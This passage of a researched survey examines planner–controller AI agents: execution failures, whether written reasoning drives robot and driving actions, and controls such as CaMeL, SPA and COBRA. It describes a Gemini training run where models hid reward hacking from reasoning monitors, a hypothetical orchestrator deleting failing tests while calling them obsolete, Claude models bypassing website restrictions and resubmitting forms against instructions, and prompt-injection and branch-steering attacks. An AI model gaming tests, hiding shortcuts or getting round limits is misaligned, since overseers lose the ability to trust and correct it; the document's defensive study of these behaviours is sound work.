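To test execution separately from planning, the researchers gave the controller the human plans. GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks, Haiku on 29.2% and Gemini on 17.3%. Since most tasks failed even with a good plan, execution was the main bottleneck. In one case, the controller had to filter for the "Safety department" but instead pressed a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. For GPT-5 nano, 34.2% of actions changed nothing on the page, and 32.0% of jumps to a web address led to a page that didn't exist.

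This kind of test is a benefit of the split, because engineers can replace one layer without changing the other. Doppalapudi and colleagues did this with their network defenders and also found that the controller mattered a great deal.

Blame is less clear for individual failures. Sometimes the model's plan split a human step into several smaller ones. In 68% of these cases with plain language, and 73% with PDDL, the controller could then complete a subgoal it had previously failed. An engineer could blame the controller for failing the large step or the planner for not dividing it. False reports can also obscure where a failure began. If a controller wrongly reports success at step two, the log will show the failure at step three.

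One round of replanning substantially raised GPT-5 nano's success rate, while Gemini gained very little. The revised plans worked better but looked less like the human ones. In PDDL plans, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of that rise may come from the instructions, which told the model to leave out completed steps if it kept the old plan. But exact matches also fell in plain-language plans, from 60.6% to 56.1%. So a plan that resembles a person's may not be one the controller can carry out.

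All these results depend on GPT-5 nano, the model that compared the plans, checked the subgoals and decided whether each task had succeeded. When the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 41 of 50 on subgoals (82%) and 43 of 50 on final outcomes (86%). The judge is therefore accurate enough to show that most tasks failed, but not to support differences of a few points. The researchers did not check its comparisons with human plans, which produced the figures of 84.6% and 70.6%. Today's models are much stronger than the three tested, so execution may no longer be the bottleneck on such tasks.

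### Changing the plan and watching the behaviour

A direct way to test whether behaviour follows a written plan is to change the plan and keep everything else the same. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Before every ten movements, it writes a few sentences that name the objects in view and the next thing to do. The researchers replaced object names, turning "stove" into "cream cheese box", for example, in the user's instruction, in the model's written plan, or in both. They ran each combination 600 times across ten tasks:

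| User's instruction | Model's written plan | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction, so the rise from 11.5% to 59.3% must come from the plan. The arm's movements clearly depend on the text. But in the second row, the plan named the wrong object and the arm still did the original task in 76.5% of runs, so anyone using the plan to predict the arm's behaviour would usually have been wrong.

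Trinh and colleagues chose these tasks because all ten take place in the same scene, so only language determines the goal. In an earlier run on three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more about the goal, a corrupted plan lowered success by only 3.2 to 6.2 percentage points. This fits Cercola and colleagues' finding that a command has little effect when the controller can guess the right decision from the scene.

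Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a similar test on four driving models. Each writes out some reasoning, such as "nudge right due to the stopped truck", and then produces a path. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

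$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}},\, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}},\, a_{\text{original}})$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between two paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. In a separate test, they left the reasoning unchanged and checked whether a path ended on the side, left or right, stated in the reasoning.

| Model | Delete the text | Change the decision | Blank the cameras | Path ends on the named side |
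|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few scenes |

ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes, on which AutoVLA's path ended on the named side in 187 of 202 cases.

AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 show that predicting behaviour is different from causing it. AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, but changing the decision in the text moves the path only a tenth as much as blanking the cameras. This is probably because the text and the path both depend on the same inputs, including a navigation instruction. Alpamayo-1.5's path responds more to edits to its text, but the unedited text predicts the car's direction no better than a coin toss.

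Of the two, prediction matters more for inspection. AutoVLA's record is reassuring as long as its text and path continue to reflect the same conclusion about the scene. They are most likely to diverge in an unusual scene, which is also where an inspector would most want to rely on the text.

The direction test may be somewhat unfair to the Alpamayo models. In the published examples, their reasoning is about small nudges, and a bend in the road can take the car the opposite way from the nudge. Still, the typical end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 1 cm apart, which is hard to explain if the text describes the path.

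Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that the reasoning had mentioned, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. They did this for 425 objects across three of the models, and the new reasoning never treated the missing object as present. But the path did not always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while the path stayed nearly the same. They do not report how often this happened.

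### Checking each step of the reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, looked for the point at which a model's driving stops matching its reasoning. Their model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and then outputs a path. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether each part was consistent with an earlier one in about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The table compares a model trained on example drives with two versions trained further with reinforcement learning. One was rewarded only for accurate paths, and the other also for consistency, as scored by a small critic model called Pinocchio.

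| Consistent pairs | Example drives only | Reward for path | Reward for path and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

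The justification and the manoeuvre almost always agree, so the text looks sensible to someone who reads nothing else. Mismatches are more likely between the description and the camera image, and between the justification and the path. An inspector can find these faults only by comparing the text with the scene and with the car's movements.

Rewarding consistency made the text match the path more closely, and increased the average path error only from 4.17 m to 4.32 m. Some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases, because Gemini also labelled the data that trained Pinocchio. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

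The consistency did not carry over well to emergencies. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model with the consistency reward changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes and its reasoning in 12, but both changed appropriately and agreed with each other in only five. Alpamayo-1.5 achieved this in three. None of the models had trained on generated images, so they might do better with real hazards, but these results give little reason to trust the written reasoning in an emergency.

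Good reasoning doesn't guarantee good driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affect the car. For example, a green light affects the car, a vehicle parked on the shoulder doesn't, and a pedestrian beside the crossing would if they stepped into the road. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, correct answers did not correlate significantly with accurate paths. But only ten of the models were built for driving, and with so few, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be significant.

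Most of these models finish writing before they act. A hierarchy in which the planner runs in the background may have a looser connection between text and action. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures the connection on simulated robot tasks by interrupting the reasoning after step $i$ and forcing the model to act:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

where $A_i$ is the action after the interruption and $A$ is the action after the full reasoning. A large difference means that the remaining steps mattered. The difference was generally smaller when the reasoning ran in the background, probably because it was out of date by the time the robot acted. The same staleness affects a person who reads the plan, because the controller may already be reacting to something that happened after the planner wrote it.

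### What stays hidden

Foutter and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the action depends only on the last written step, $p(a \mid z_K)$. TypeFly comes close to this at the level of skills, because the drone runs exactly the program that GPT-4 writes. A person who reads the program can work out which skills the drone will call in each situation. Most controllers, however, also observe the scene directly, which they need to do to steer around a chair, so the scene can affect the action without going through the plan.

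People can't read a latent command that a planner sends to a controller. ORION writes out its reasoning, but its path planner receives a learned vector instead of the text. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote the text to give the opposite decision, the path moved no more than it did after a paraphrase. The text may still describe the path correctly, but it isn't the command that produces the path. Waymo's readable lists of objects have a similar limitation, since the decoder can use learned vectors as well as the lists.

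The controller's own decisions can be hard to inspect for a different reason: there are too many of them. In the web study, each subgoal covered only about two clicks or other actions, so a person could review them all. Helix 02's middle layer sets targets for the robot's joints 200 times a second, so a subgoal that takes ten seconds involves 2,000 sets of targets. Engineers can record them, but they can't tell from the record why the controller chose those targets.

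The planner's messages also often leave out its reasons. Suppose a coding orchestrator has to make a program pass its tests and decides that the quickest way is to delete the ones that fail. It might tell a worker to "remove the obsolete tests in this folder". The message is readable and the worker follows it exactly, but a reviewer would need to see the orchestrator's reasoning to know that the tests weren't obsolete. Written reasoning can reveal things that a written plan leaves out, if the model keeps writing them down.

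### When training penalises written reasoning

An accident at Google shows how training can stop a model from doing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut to get a good score without doing the task properly. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. The accident happened in a small run that was not part of Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model.

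Open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, measured by how often terms related to hacking appeared. But its solutions showed 26% more signs of shortcuts than at the start, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones about quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

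Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer calculated from the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model may also be able to hide its reasoning without such an accident. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often evade monitoring when it has a motive, but evading it makes the model worse at hard tasks. Monitoring should therefore be most reliable when the model needs to write out its reasoning to succeed.

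The result applies only partly to written plans. A model can take a shortcut that it left out of its reasoning, but a controller may not carry out a step that the planner left out of the plan. The plan is therefore somewhat more likely than private reasoning to show what the agent will do. It can still misstate the reasons, since the orchestrator could order the tests deleted and describe them as obsolete. The plan is also a less reliable guide when the controller is itself a capable language model, because a worker told only to "make the tests pass" could decide to delete them without being told to.

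Training a planner to write plans that a monitor approves of would put the same pressure on its plans as on the reasoning in Google's run. The planner could learn to describe the same actions in more acceptable words. Pinocchio also rewards a model for what it writes, but it compares the text with the scene and the path, so a harmless-sounding justification for the wrong path should lose reward. That seems safer than penalising particular words, though a model could still learn to write whatever justification best fits a path it chose for other reasons. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that fully consistent reasoning can still have no influence on the action.

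## Does the split make an agent easier to control?

To control an agent, people must be able to change its plan, forbid some of its actions and stop it. The boundary between planner and controller is a convenient place to do this, because every command has to cross it and a person or program can block any of them there.

### Steering with human-written plans

A person can control an agent most directly by writing its plan. This works only if the controller follows the plan, which seems to depend on training. Paglieri and colleagues gave human-written plans to the small Llama model they had trained to play the survival game Crafter. One plan told it to go east, fight a skeleton and then collect iron ore. Another told it to enter a cave and seal itself in with a stone block for the night, which it had not done in any training run. With such plans, the agent completed the game by collecting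 diamonds, which it never did without human-written plans.

The agent could do this only after reinforcement learning. After imitation training alone, in which it learned to copy a larger model's games, the agent followed people's plans less consistently and made more mistakes in fights. This may be because imitation rewards a model for producing a plausible plan and a plausible action, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it when acting on the plan works.

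The evidence for steering consists of example games, with no success rate. One model wrote both the plans and the actions, so the result may not hold when the planner and controller are separate models. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized the agent more for planning, it played almost as well with fewer plans, which saved tokens but left a person fewer plans to edit.

### Lists, approvals, checks and permissions

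A fixed list of permitted commands is the simplest restriction. If the household robot's planner can call only `go`, `pick`, `place`, `open_door` and `turn_on`, it has no command for placing an order online, however bad its plan is. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a drug-discovery assistant that works this way. Ordinary software checks each plan against a register of tools and, if the plan names an unregistered tool, rejects the whole plan before any of it runs.

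A list can't prevent misuse of the commands on it. The robot may need `place` to put a cup on a table, but the same command can put a towel on a hot stove. In an office example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an attacker may get an agent that is allowed to send email to send out confidential data in a plausible message. The strictest lists avoid this by containing only complete, harmless actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that can send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings, and never receives the results of its actions. This agent is very hard to misuse, but it can't do much.

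Approval before execution can catch a permitted command in the wrong place, such as the towel on the stove. *Plover* (2026), a system for agents that operate apps through their screens, lets the user edit a plan's pending steps but not its completed ones. Its planner must also stop and ask when it meets sensitive data such as a password. Approval covers only what the plan contains, so it can't prevent the controller from picking up the wrong cup. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and someone who has approved 200 harmless plans probably won't read the next one as carefully as the first. Asking only about payments, deletions and other steps that are hard to undo would at least reduce the number of decisions.

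Software can check every command without getting tired. *PlanGuard* (2026) adds a second planner that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and lists the calls it expects. The software blocks calls to any tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is listed but the details of the call differ, a language model judges whether the intention is the same, because harmless differences such as "last_week" and "lastweek" are common. This judgement can be wrong. The strict comparison of tool names also blocks steps that nobody could have predicted. For example, a robot may not be able to open a closed kitchen door if the second planner didn't expect the door to be closed.

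Separate permissions limit the damage when one layer goes wrong. If an orchestrator pays a company's bills and a worker reads the invoices, the worker needs access to the files but not to the bank account. An attacker who takes over the worker can't make a payment directly, but can still have it write "pay this account urgently" in its report. If the orchestrator acts on that, the payment goes through despite the separate permissions.

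One remedy is to restrict what a report can contain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but the answer can't include a request from the file.

### Planners that never read untrusted text

A stricter remedy is to never show the planner the contents of files, emails or web pages. This is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A layered agent can prevent such text from changing the sequence of actions, even if its models are still easy to fool.

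The best-known design of this type is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
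3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the second model to extract it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The planner never sees the answer.
5. Before each tool call, a rule checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to John, and gives John's address. The program reads the calendar, has the second model tidy up the text and emails the result. An attacker who has planted instructions in a calendar entry can't add another email or change the recipient, because both are already fixed in the program. The attacker can still change the text that John receives. If the program had to find John's address in an old message, the attacker might supply a false one, but the labels allow a rule that blocks emails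 to any address that came from an untrusted source.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally states the general property that, with a fixed plan, an injection cannot add a call and can only make an answer wrong. A wrong answer can still do harm. In one of the paper's examples, the reading model copies private notes into a reply, which the program then sends. Labels on the data can stop that, but a program that branches on an answer can still leak information. An attacker who can make the answer depend on a secret and see which branch runs learns part of the secret.

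Reports differ widely on how much this protection reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks at "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo, a test with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun with adapted code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, which lets the model choose its next call after seeing earlier results, completed 59 but let some attacks through. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49. The set-ups differed, so the exact loss is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

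Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured the effect of the checks on information flow separately. Their planner also writes the whole plan before any tool runs. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 53% with the checks off. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside information to decide an important action, as many ordinary tasks require. For example, an agent can't pay an invoice without taking the amount and account number from it, and a check based only on where those numbers came from can't distinguish an honest invoice from a forged one.

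SPA also addresses attacks that take effect in a later request. An agent might save a malicious invoice on Monday and receive a request to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday" on Tuesday. SPA's planner gets a description of the saved item but not its contents, and the contents still carry their label when the program uses them. In a test with several requests in a row, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, while the share of tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

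Another drawback is that the planner no longer receives reports about what happened. Detailed reports greatly improved replanning in the trucks and parking experiments, but they can also carry an attacker's text to the planner. CaMeL blocks these reports, so the planner has to anticipate every problem before it starts.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested how far a planner can anticipate what happens when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Their planner writes a program with many branches. At each stage, one model describes the screen, another checks a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.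 A person can read such a program before approving it, but that is a lot of work for a task like changing a setting.

Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 31 (28%) on its first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. The 57% figure, which is the one in the paper's summary, depends on having some way to pick out the successful attempt. With one attempt per task, a smaller model, UI-TARS, completed 24.4% of all tasks without protection and about 22% with it, even though the protected version had a much larger model as its planner. Its apparent improvement to 29.0% comes from giving the protected version three attempts.

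The branches also allow a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, that works without adding any action to the plan. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie banner. The program already contains a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and arrives at the attacker's website.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built 101 tasks to measure this problem. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against one with an isolated planner. Their system, COBRA, reduced the success rate to 0% by giving each branch separate permissions. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planner lists the websites, operations and values that each branch may use. Ordinary software then checks every outgoing web request and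 tool call, because the effect of a click can't be determined from the click itself. A branch's permissions lapse when the program leaves it. If no trusted source can supply an important value, COBRA asks the user for it during planning.

COBRA kept 97% of the usefulness of the isolated planner, not of an unprotected agent. The 0% attack success rate shows that COBRA enforces the branch's limits, since the test counts an attack as successful if a harmful request breaks them. It is weaker evidence that the planner sets the right limits. Actions that don't go through the network, such as deleting a local file, can escape the checks.

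### Harmless commands that add up

A rule that checks each call separately can miss a harmful combination of calls. Putting a towel on a cold stove is harmless, and so is turning on an empty stove, but a robot that does both may start a fire.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL checks the whole program before it runs. It turns the program into a map of the states the agent could be in and the steps between them. A model checker, which is software that examines every possible path through such a map, then tests rules about order and completeness. One of their examples is an agent that investigates security alerts and can isolate a computer, which means cutting it off from the network:

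$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{isolate} \Rightarrow \text{approval requested})$$

The symbol $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path", so the rule forbids any plan that could isolate a computer without first requesting approval.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variations. In one variation, the agent isolated the computer before confirming that it was the right one, and in another it opened an incident ticket that nobody would close. The new check caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL's call-by-call rules caught one. They deliberately chose rules that call-by-call checks can't easily express, so the six misses show that the gap exists but don't measure how often it matters.

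Checking in advance can miss problems. Someone must first think of each rule, such as the one about towels and stoves. The approval rule above requires the agent only to request approval, not to receive it, so the plan is safe only if the program waits for approval after the request. Of the 28 CaMeL rules that Nikolaou and colleagues tried to check in advance, six depended on facts available only during execution, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. An agent therefore needs checks both before and during execution.

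The designs also differ in what happens after a plan fails the check. Nikolaou and colleagues' system shows the planner a path that breaks the rule and asks for a corrected plan. SPA ends the task, so that the planner can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. Allowing corrections should let some useful tasks continue, but it also gives the planner more chances to satisfy a rule's wording while missing its purpose.

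### Workers that exceed their commands

All these checks on plans and commands depend on the controller roughly following its commands. Unlike a drone's attitude loop, a capable language model with general tools can do something else.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

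The same behavior would undermine a hierarchy, though these incidents were not a test of planners and workers. A worker that gets around a restriction may report success without mentioning the workaround, and then neither the planner nor a person gets to decide whether to change the plan.

Limiting the worker's permissions is therefore safer than relying on the wording of its command. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page. If the model had been unable to submit forms, the misunderstanding would have been harmless. But some models also found ways around technical limits on their tools, so permissions are not a complete safeguard.

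### Which layer may overrule which?

An agent needs something that can stop it when the other controls fail. In robots this is usually a fast layer, such as TypeGo's reflexes, which can interrupt any task, or the safety controller in *FaSTrack*, which takes over at the edge of a proven error bound. For software agents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a layer can prevent harm that nobody noticed in the plan, but only if it detects the danger in time and is authorised to intervene.

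A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows what can happen without that authority. An Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), both Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking and Uber's own driving system could brake the SUV automatically.

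Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. The companies gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent it a braking command, and the engineers avoided that conflict by disabling one layer.

Uber's designers worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres, so the system delayed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking very abruptly. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the system gave no alert. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the system braked. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and slowed down gradually.

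| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification kept changing, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | The system sounded a warning and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel |

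At 1.2 s before impact, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 m from the pedestrian. Police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². Its stopping distance was therefore

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 21\text{ m}$$

Immediate full braking might just have stopped the SUV in time, assuming the brakes took full effect at once. The SUV covered almost 19 of the 22 m during the second when braking was suppressed.

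Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system active, varying how the pedestrian walked. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the results may be too favourable. But Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 s before impact, only 0.2 s before Uber's system recognised the emergency, so the two systems differed more in what they were allowed to do next than in timing.

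Uber relied on the operator as the final safeguard. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to counter. A person who approves an agent's plans all day is in a similar position, since almost every plan is fine.

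After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. It also let that system brake as hard as its limits allowed to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

A sensible general rule is that the planner can't switch off the layer that stops the agent, and that a stop command takes priority when two layers disagree. The drawback is that false alarms also stop the agent. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test vehicle. The NTSB doesn't attribute these to needless braking, but they show why a car can't treat every sudden stop as safe. Designers have to make the stopping layer accurate enough to trust, because delaying its commands or disabling it to avoid false alarms also removes the protection in real emergencies.
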